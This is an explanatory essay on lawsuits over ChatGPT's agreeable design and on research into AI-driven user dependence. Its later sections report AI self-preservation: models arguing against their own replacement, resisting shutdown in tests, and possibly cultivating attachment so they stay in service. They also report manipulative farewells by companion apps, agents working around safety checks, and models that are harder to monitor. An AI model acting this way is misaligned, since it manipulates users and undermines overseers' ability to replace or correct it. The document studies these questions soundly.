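On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say ChatGPT then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and coaching some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to tell it personal things and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

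The states attribute the design to commercial motives. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company at the announcement of joining a race "to have the most users". The eight suits are not the product of eight separate investigations, however. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those that the states had just settled with Meta over social media and teenagers.

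Most of the claims rest on consumer protection law, so the states have to show that OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly, not that anyone found ChatGPT hard to leave. Nebraska also invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*), which makes the product's design more central to the case. The states want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

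OpenAI responds that it has built protections for young users that many rival products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, possibly after all the incidents in the complaints. OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

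Those figures, if right, count against the idea that ChatGPT holds most teenagers for hours, but they don't refute the allegation about vulnerable ones. If 98% of teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and the other 2% for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a group that monitors children's media, also doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Her organisation found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

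The word "designed" will probably be the hardest part to prove. Florida, which sued in June, quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenAI said it hadn't intended this side effect. On the evidence so far, nobody at the company set out to make the model flatter users. Staff chose a reward signal that favoured flattery, tracked a metric that rose with it and overrode colleagues who had noticed something wrong. A court could treat those decisions as a design choice or a mistake.

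Internal records would reveal more than the public accounts do. In a separate inquiry led by New York and California, New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents, including some on its work on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. These could show whether OpenAI ever used return visits to score a model's answers in training, and how often good usage figures led it to release a version that testers disliked.

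## What relationship-seeking behaviour and repeated use do to people

If New York's subpoena produced proof that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to bring people back, that would show what the company wanted, but not whether a warm or flattering chatbot makes anyone dependent on it. People might enjoy the warmth without needing it, or tire of it within weeks. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in friendliness, then follow those people long enough to see what changes.

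In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how relationship-seeking behaviour by AI affected 2,028 British adults over four weeks. This behaviour consists of outputs that build a personal bond, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of caring about the user.

### Adjusting warmth by degrees

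Instructing a model to be friendly gives poor control, because a user can ask it to stop. The researchers changed the model's internal calculations instead. When Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team took about 16,000 pairs of answers, one friendly and one distant, and used them to train another list of numbers, a steering vector v. Adding v to the activations h at one middle layer makes friendly answers more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely:

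h′ = h + λ × v

The multiplier λ controls how warm the model is. At zero, the model behaves as Meta released it. The trial used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). In a preliminary test, 297 people found the model steadily friendlier as λ rose and found that its answers stayed coherent.

Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, for a fixed wage. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss their emotional lives and half to debate British policy. Half also had a version with memory, which received summaries of their earlier conversations. Participants rated the assistant after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. The table gives the average difference between the two warm settings and the two cold ones.

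| What participants reported, on scales of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The assistant is engaging | +7.4 |
| The assistant is likeable | +5.4 |
| The assistant is helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations are over) | +6.0 |
| Reliance (wanting its help between sessions, acting on its advice) | +2.7 |
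| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people with a gambling habit, for example, may keep wanting to gamble even as they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues saw a mild version of this. The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while separation distress rose in every group, and faster with warm versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant.

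Sadness at losing a product makes it harder to leave, so the result supports the claim that a friendly manner makes a product stickier. But the effect is modest, and the comparison probably exaggerates it, because the cold versions were deliberately stiff and few companies would sell an assistant like that. The 6 points are the difference between a chummy assistant and a stiff one, so a company would gain less by warming up an ordinary one.

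The trial's one behavioural test gave weaker results than the questionnaires. At the end, the researchers told participants the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. Participants given a warm version were not detectably more likely to say goodbye than those given a cold one.

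Averages can also hide the people most affected, so the researchers looked at each participant's trend. For 23% of them, liking fell while wanting rose. This happened to roughly 25% of people who used a warm version and 21% of those who used a cold one, or one more person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The difference was larger between people who discussed their emotions with a warm version and people who debated policy with a cold one, at one more person for every 11. The method counts only the direction of each trend, so these groups include people whose feelings barely changed, and the researchers did not diagnose addiction.

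Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and fell at 1, where the assistant apparently became too warm. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their steered model at 0.28. Models had been getting warmer by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies were therefore approaching the level of warmth that produced the most attachment, whether or not they intended to.

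Memory had little effect, as in the Google DeepMind trial, although participants noticed it and it moved them about 3 points towards seeing the assistant as a friend. Memory may have added little because warmth already made the assistant feel personalised. People with a warm assistant that had no memory found it 13 points more personalised than people with a cold assistant found theirs.

Conversation topic affected reliance more than the assistant's manner did. People who discussed their emotions scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy. That gap was about three times the effect of warmth, and it widened over the month. Discussing emotions had no detectable benefit for their emotional health, and they ended the month slightly worse off than the policy group.

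Outside the laboratory, people seem to be asking chatbots more often for verdicts on subjective personal matters, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that such requests became more common between 2023 and 2026 in a set of 68,000 public prompts. It also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who were often unaware of how much they did this and unhappy when they saw it. Reliance that people regret once they notice it fails Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance. But the paper attributes this reliance partly to people's belief that AI is all-knowing and partly to how the models answer.

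### Why early ratings overstate approval

The lead of the warm versions narrowed from both sides. Ratings of how engaging they were fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Between the first session and the twentieth, that makes

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points

which is nearly all of the 7 points lost. Slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold assistant and starting to like it.

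Companies usually train models on ratings of single conversations, which are collected when warmth is most appealing. Suppose a company is choosing between a warm version and a plain one, and it deducts 6 points from the warm version for being less accurate. Warmth adds 11 points to first-session ratings, which outweighs the deduction, so the company ships the warm version. After four weeks warmth adds only 4 points, and the plain version comes out ahead. It is plausible that the warm version would be less accurate, because steering Llama towards warmth also made it agree with users much more often on standard tests of sycophancy.

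Collecting ratings later would correct this mistake. Counting return visits might not, because people can still want to return after their liking has faded. If so, a company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with a retention metric to capture longer-term effects would keep rewarding warmth after people had stopped enjoying it. The British trial can't confirm this because its participants were paid to return.

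### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Besides being warm, some companion apps try to stop people leaving the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app whose maker is a public benefit corporation, produced none.

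The researchers conclude that an app's purpose shapes how its characters say goodbye, but one app with better behaviour is weak evidence for that. Chai also complicates the conclusion, because it had the lowest rate of the five even though its maker had reported, two years earlier, choosing replies by engagement signals. On Character.ai, users write many of the characters, so a possessive line may come from the character's author rather than the company.

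De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such lines work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with one of six fixed messages, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time the person stayed afterwards |
|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds |
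| A plea that Jessie needs the user | 42 seconds |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer first | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment did not explain this. The hint worked because it made people curious, while people sent many of the extra messages after the other replies out of anger. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people kept writing out of politeness, and some reassured the chatbot.

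The most effective tactic made a 15-minute session about 9% longer, which a company tracking minutes of use would count as a success. But in a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, and needy and coercive lines had the largest effect. If people act on those intentions, the tactics lengthen sessions but reduce lock-in over time.

### Flattering advice

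People who met a clinging chatbot often recognised what it was doing, but flattery is harder to notice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often described a flattering model as "objective" or "fair". The paper covers three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's conduct as justified and morally acceptable for one group, and as unjustified and unacceptable for the other. These instructions appear in a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

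People whose assistant took their side were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its answers 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points. Another of the experiments also varied the assistant's tone, and people responded to the approval, while a friendly, human-sounding style had no detectable effect on their willingness to return.

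The title's claim that flattery "promotes dependence" is stronger than the evidence. Participants said whether they would use the chatbot again, but nobody measured whether they did, and being willing to return is much weaker than being unable to stop. The experiment also had no neutral assistant for comparison, so some of the 13% may come from people who were put off by a chatbot that condemned them. A polite, balanced assistant might have done nearly as well as the flattering one. Each participant also had only one session, and in the British trial warmth had its greatest advantage in the first session.

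### Evidence that manner matters little

Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports less worrying results from an experiment with 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. Participants did not prefer a more flattering assistant. On average, its advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings, because its information had more effect than its flattery. Leading models were also not becoming more flattering over time. Studies may disagree about what users prefer because their tasks differ. Someone describing their own quarrel has more to gain from approval than someone making an economic choice.

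Warmth may also do little to make people follow advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to decide whether a fictional city threatened by floods should set aside a budget for the risks of a new barrier system, as experts recommended. Participants then talked to an assistant that used the same prepared arguments against the experts in every condition. The assistant either was warm, with praise and emojis, tailored its explanations to the participant's job or hobbies, did both, or did neither.

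With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed that rate. The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most, but the version with both warmth and tailoring lowered it almost as much.

The experiment is only a partial answer to the British trial. Greetings and emojis convey little warmth, the session was short, and nothing in the fictional city affected the participants personally. Yazan and colleagues also measured reliance by whether people changed one decision after reading an argument, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked about a month's habits. Even so, the two results are compatible. Warmth added less than 3 points out of 100 to reliance over four weeks, and an effect that small could easily go undetected among 407 people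 in one sitting. More than half of the people who had sided with the experts changed their minds after reading plain bullet points, so people evidently defer to an assistant even when it isn't warm.

### Doing worse without help

People can also become dependent on an assistant that makes no attempt to bond with them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants solved fraction problems of increasing difficulty. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. A control group worked unaided throughout.

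| Experiment | Solved alone at the end, after using AI | Solved alone at the end, without earlier AI | Skipped at the end, after using AI | Skipped at the end, without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's result is too large because of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers, an option the control group didn't have. When the second experiment instead excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. The loss of performance appeared in all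 three experiments, so it is better established than the loss of persistence.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the higher score, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

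Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels slower and harder. Each use of the assistant would then make the next more tempting. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. But the control group had more practice, which could explain the same results, and the AI group may have been annoyed at losing its help. The control group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it only repeated solutions they had already seen, so the experiment doesn't rule out annoyance.

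The effects appeared in tests given immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and nobody knows whether they would fade by the next morning or accumulate over years of daily use. In a trial that Liu and colleagues cite, high-school students also did worse on their own after practising with GPT-4, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

This kind of dependence supports the usefulness explanation. The assistant in the sidebar had no personality, no memory of earlier sessions and no features meant to bring people back. People took its answers because they were correct and took no effort to get. A company could build an assistant that offers hints first, but most participants in the second experiment wanted answers, and customers like them could easily switch to a competitor that gave answers immediately. An assistant can therefore weaken its users' skills even if nobody designed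 it to keep them using it.

The loss of unaided skill also raises shutdown cost much more than switching cost. Suppose a person can solve 95 problems out of 100 with any good assistant. Before using one, she could solve 77 alone, as the control group did in the improved fractions experiment, so she would solve 18 fewer without AI. If her unaided score drops to 71, that gap grows by a third, to 24. She still loses nothing by moving from ChatGPT to Gemini, because Gemini gives her the same answers.

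Attachment to a particular companion can tie a user to one company, because a rival can't supply the same character. But even the warm assistants in the British trial left people more interested in AI companionship in general, which any company could sell them. Losing skills could also make switching a little harder. A programmer who can no longer judge code without help will find it harder to tell whether a competitor's assistant writes better code, so she may stay with the one she has.

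## What the models themselves contribute

In the British trial, the researchers set the assistant's warmth by hand, so its friendliness was not evidence about the model. In a commercial product, the friendliness comes from training, and a user who finds it hard to leave may reasonably suspect the chatbot itself. That suspicion is more plausible if it doesn't assume the chatbot is plotting against its owners.

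### The case for agency

Companies withdraw old models to save money but hesitate when many customers would object, so a model that people would miss is more likely to stay in service. If a model is capable enough to work this out, and training has left it with any goal that depends on staying in service, it has a reason to make people need it. It doesn't have to remember earlier conversations or coordinate with copies of itself, because every chat runs the same parameters and would tend to produce the same tactic. It could make people need it without disobeying anyone, by being warm, remembering a birthday and writing slightly eccentric code.

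When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it within days. Models trained since then can learn from public accounts of the episode that such protests work. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal.

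The argument shows a motive that a model could have, but not that any model has acted on it. Two simpler explanations would account for the same degree of user attachment.

| Grade of contribution | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding habit | Training rewards outputs that people like, and the same outputs make the product hard to leave | The outputs appear whether or not the model's future is in question, and they fade when the developer changes the reward |
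| Copied persona | Users post prompts that call up a particular character, and the prompts that people copy most become the most common | The character's distinctive traits follow the copied text into new accounts and other companies' models |
| Planned retention | The model makes users need it because it would otherwise be replaced | Such outputs increase when the model learns that it faces replacement, including where training never rewarded them |

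Only planned retention meets the definition of agency that this inquiry began with. Models certainly have habits that bind users to them. The flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was one, and the friendly manner of open-weight models is probably another.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resisting shutdown in a way that provides usable signs of planned retention. The definition includes pleading, bargaining, asking for backups, playing on the user's guilt and enlisting the user to argue against the decision. It excludes ordinary farewells, comforting the user and helping with a handover. The goodbyes that ChatGPT users posted in the autumn of 2026 would be hard to classify, since a list of shared memories can be a farewell or an appeal to guilt. Even a clear plea would need to be compared with what the model writes when it faces no threat.

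### The removal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it the same day. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. The company had underestimated the reaction, although there had been a hint five days before the launch, when some 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes both events. Some ChatGPT users had lost a working routine, and others felt they had lost a friend. On the Sunday after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would return and called removing it suddenly "a mistake".

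OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. By late September the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o a second time, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise.

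That 0.1% is hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez took it to mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Sensor Tower's estimate of 440 million would make it 440,000. The percentage also seems to include people on free accounts, who couldn't select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. That is still a small group, and a company that cared only about its number of users could annoy it with little consequence.

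*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) gives the fullest account of why people protested the first time. It examines 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% showed dependence on the model for work, 27% emotional attachment, and 6% both. These shares are low partly because 59% of the posts fitted none of the study's ten codes. One creative professional called the loss "a huge blow to business". Another user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

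Lai also found that posts mentioning the loss of choice were more likely to make claims about users' rights. Using keyword lists, she found such claims in 28% of these posts and 15% of the others. Language about friendship and grief was not detectably more common. The strongest result came from posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", where 52% mentioned rights, but there were only 31 of these, so it depends on 16 posts. Both keyword lists may also be picking up the same angry, political way of writing. Lai presents the result as an association, and it is reasonable to conclude from it that the abrupt removal gave people a grievance on top of their attachment.

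Wu followed the hashtag for much longer and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted them into categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of work. Users kept their stored history after the switch, so it makes sense that they complained mostly about what had changed.

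None of Wu's categories covers the model asking users for help. Only 1.6% of the posts that gave reasons fell outside the six main categories, so users can't often have given such a request as their chief reason, although the coding may have filed a few under trust. A plea in August is also unlikely because GPT-4o disappeared on launch day, and users had almost no chance to discuss its removal with it. Any deliberate attempt by the model to bind users would have had to come earlier, before its removal was announced. Before the February retirement, users had 15 days to tell GPT-4o the date. OpenAI holds those conversations, and they would be the best place to look for pleading.

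A model habit that binds users is enough to explain what is known about GPT-4o. Training had made it warm and agreeable, some people came to rely on it, and their protests when OpenAI withdrew it delayed its final retirement by about six months. OpenAI now offers the manner they liked as a setting in newer models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remained available to developers through the API, but according to Wu, the later version that ChatGPT users had known was removed from the API on 17 February, so anyone who rebuilds a companion there gets a version unchanged since November 2024.

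The case also shows that stickiness can work against the company that created it. OpenAI wanted these customers to stay with ChatGPT, but some became attached to one version of it, which the company then had to keep running.

### Personas that users copy

Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who went further than protesting. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who believed that their chatbot had "awakened". Many had posted similar material, in which the chatbots' personas (the characters a model plays in conversation) wrote about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, and marked their messages with strings of alchemical symbols.

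In Lopez's account, the typical case began in April 2025, usually with GPT-4o. The user introduced the persona on Reddit, and within weeks it was writing most of the user's posts. Many users and their personas then published "seeds", short prompts meant to call up similar personas for other people, or "spores", longer files that let one particular persona continue in a new chat or another company's model. Others campaigned for AI rights or wrote manifestos, some intended for the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

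Lopez compares the personas that harm their users to parasites. A biological parasite usually has no intentions. It follows its instincts, and the parasites that spread are the ones that remain. Seeds could spread in the same way, without a model that plans. Suppose that 2,400 people read a posted seed and one in 400 tries it. Three of those six get the persona, the same rate as in Lopez's own attempts, and on average half of those three post the seed again. Each posting then leads to 1.5 more, so the persona spreads. If a new model responds to the seed only one time in five, each posting leads to 0.6 more, and the persona gradually dies out.

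Lopez considers that the personas might be friends, deliberate parasites, or the first clumsy attempts at a takeover, and she thinks mostly unplanned parasitism is most likely. But she also writes that the return of GPT-4o may not have been luck, and that future models "will know it works". Her only evidence for the suspicion about luck is that the campaign to bring GPT-4o back succeeded. Her point about future models doesn't depend on that suspicion, since they can read about the campaign either way.

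Her method limits what anyone can conclude from the cases. She searched for accounts of this kind and recognised them partly by their spirals and symbols, so their resemblance is unsurprising. People who met such a persona and closed the window left no record for her to find. Even several thousand cases would be around 0.001% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time. She also found few complete transcripts, without which it is hard to tell whether the user or the model first proposed a project.

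The most substantial objection concerned the users' role. The commenter nostalgebraist argued that people who believe a sentient being needs their help will naturally post on its behalf, and that calling them hosts is like describing Christians as people infected by a text, without mentioning what they believe. On this view the behaviour is misguided altruism. Lopez replied that the relationship could harm users even if their motives were good, and that the personas had encouraged an inflated sense of importance. Other readers thought the personas had merely strengthened existing beliefs. Lopez herself lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors.

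Another commenter asked how much a seed transmits. It might work like a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in a way they already could. The seed would then trigger something the model had learned in training, and the persona would be closer to a binding habit. Researchers could test this by giving two seeds with different quirks to several models. If the quirks follow the seed, users are copying a persona. If every seed produces the same character in a given model, the character comes from the model. As evidence for copying, one reader reported that a short text had recreated his persona in models from five companies.

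A portable persona can weaken lock-in to a company. A user who can move a companion to Gemini in a text file is freer to leave ChatGPT than the person who thought their companion Rui could exist only in GPT-4o. Users may find it hard to give up the persona even as it becomes easier to leave the company that hosts it.

### What models answer about their own retirement

The simplest way to look for signs that a model wants to be kept is to ask it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same parameters but have different safeguards. The tests included about 25 automated interviews on each of 41 questions about the model's circumstances, including its retirement. Mythos 5.1 accepted retirement on condition that Anthropic keeps its parameters, and objected to their deletion where keeping them is feasible. It rated keeping old models'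 parameters above continuing to offer those models to the public. Anthropic concluded that self-preservation was "largely absent" as a motive in the model's answers.

A model that had planned to make itself indispensable would presumably care most about staying in service, so these answers are weak evidence against planning. Anthropic had already promised to preserve its models' parameters, so Mythos 5.1 asked for something it was going to get. In 94% of its responses, it added that training might be the reason it answered positively. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 3* had complained that an earlier Claude model answered such questions as if it had been trained in how to answer them. A model with such a plan would also have good reason to give the same reassuring answers.

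Older Claude models gave similar answers. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was neutral about its retirement but asked the company to support users who had grown attached to a retiring model. That request is close to the opposite of enlisting those users' help. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, wrote that it was "at peace" with retirement, though it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. It also asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter.

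Anthropic then kept Opus 3 available to all paying subscribers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose this model partly because it was interesting to study and partly because many users loved it. So affection can help keep a model in service, as the case for agency assumes. But on the published evidence, Opus 3 had not asked users for anything.

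### Arguing against a replacement

Asking a model for a recommendation may reveal more than asking about its feelings. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model faced every decision twice, once with instructions that cast it as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The test scores were the same both times, so a consistent adviser would give the same recommendation.

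The researchers defined a model's self-preservation rate as how often it argued for keeping the old system when cast as the old one, and for installing the new system when cast as the new one. The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 61% for GPT-5.2, 78% for a fast version of Grok 4, and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models gave reasons familiar from the economics of lock-in. When cast as the old system, they often warned of switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had never mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when cast as the newcomer. A firm that heeded the old system's warnings might keep a worse product solely because of them.

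When the researchers asked models to judge the same pairs as outsiders, the models also tended to keep the old system if the improvement was tiny. As the improvement grew, the outsiders switched to the new system sooner than models cast as the old system did, so the reluctance goes beyond ordinary caution. In a variant where the old system was a known security risk, six models still showed the bias in 31% to 78% of cases.

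It is less clear that this is self-preservation, because a model told that it is the system in use may be playing the part it was given. The outsider condition doesn't rule this out, because the outsider has no side to take. A useful additional test would make the model the spokesman for an unrelated product, such as an accounting package. If it defended that product just as stubbornly, the result would be about advocacy. Some of the other results already point toward advocacy. An instruction to put the company's interests first cut one model's rate from 77% to 48%, and giving that model's reasoning version time to think brought it down to 33%. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the rate doesn't reveal a motive.

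The most telling experiment used real products and included the models' own successors, where self-entrenchment should be easiest to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. GPT-5.1 also preferred GPT-5.2 to outside rivals. These preferences match the developers' commercial interests, but the experiment can't show whether they come from deliberate tuning or from training text about product families. A model might also treat a successor as a continuation of itself, and describing the newcomer as a further-trained version of the old system did lower the bias. But none of these results look like a model trying to keep its place against its developer's wishes.

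Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred in the other direction. It agreed to give way to nearly every challenger, including some with worse scores, so its low rate in the main test may reflect excessive deference more than good judgement.

### Whether any model has cultivated dependence to survive

No published case shows a model making people dependent on it to avoid replacement. Existing evidence covers only parts of this behavior. Kran and colleagues measured how readily models build a sense of friendship, but their prompts didn't threaten the model with replacement. Migliarini and colleagues included that threat, but in a written scenario with no user who could become attached. The Decoder reports that some Claude models acted to avoid shutdown in tests, and that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in fictional scenarios about its replacement. These findings are more alarming, but they don't involve winning over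 users. In 2026, AI agents have acted against their developers' wishes, for example by working around safety checks, though Anthropic found that in its own rare cases the aim was to finish a user's task.

Developers' ability to train a model to encourage lock-in is easier to establish than their motive for doing so. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training data written to make a model argue for its own continuation. The model was meant to cite what would be lost, including accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work, while admitting its conflict of interest and leaving the decision to humans. In one version of the data, the same considerations could appear as ordinary advice about switching costs and disruption to users. A customer could not tell from that advice that it began as an argument for the model's survival.

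The lack of a published case is also weaker evidence than it would be for a behaviour that shows up at once. Dependence can take months to form, while most safety tests last one conversation, and the companies hold the long conversations that would reveal a pattern. Reading a model's written reasoning may help less than it used to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what that reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found no long-running deception when it monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, but people who use an AI at work, under supervision and with colleagues nearby, are probably not the easiest to make dependent.

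## Telling the explanations apart

Without access to users' long conversations, people outside the companies have to rely mostly on how many customers stay. High retention may be a sign of lock-in, but it fits all three explanations equally well.

### Why high retention decides nothing

Suppose an observer wonders why people stay with a certain assistant. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the main reason is stickiness engineered by the company, a 40% chance that it is usefulness, and a 10% chance that the model has entrenched itself. The company then announces that 80% of its customers were still with it after a year. Each explanation makes a figure like that likely, so she puts its probability at 90% under all three. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the news under that explanation:

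stickiness : usefulness : entrenchment = 0.5 × 0.9 : 0.4 × 0.9 : 0.1 × 0.9 = 5 : 4 : 1

The odds are still 5 to 4 to 1, as they were before the announcement, so she has learned nothing about the cause. Ten more companies with equally loyal customers wouldn't help her, because the 0.9 would cancel out each time.

She would learn more if the company let customers take their whole history to a rival and the number leaving doubled the next month. She might give that result a 70% chance under stickiness, 20% under usefulness and 30% under entrenchment. Multiplying these by her earlier probabilities gives 0.35, 0.08 and 0.03, so the updated probabilities are 76%, 17% and 7%. Her inputs are guesses, but the odds change because an export tool should have a different effect under each explanation.

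Retention is low among consumers who pay for AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of American card payments, puts annual retention at between 20% and 45% across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts this with a median of 91% for business software but concedes that the two are not directly comparable. The 91% measures revenue retained from firms, which have much more to move if they switch.

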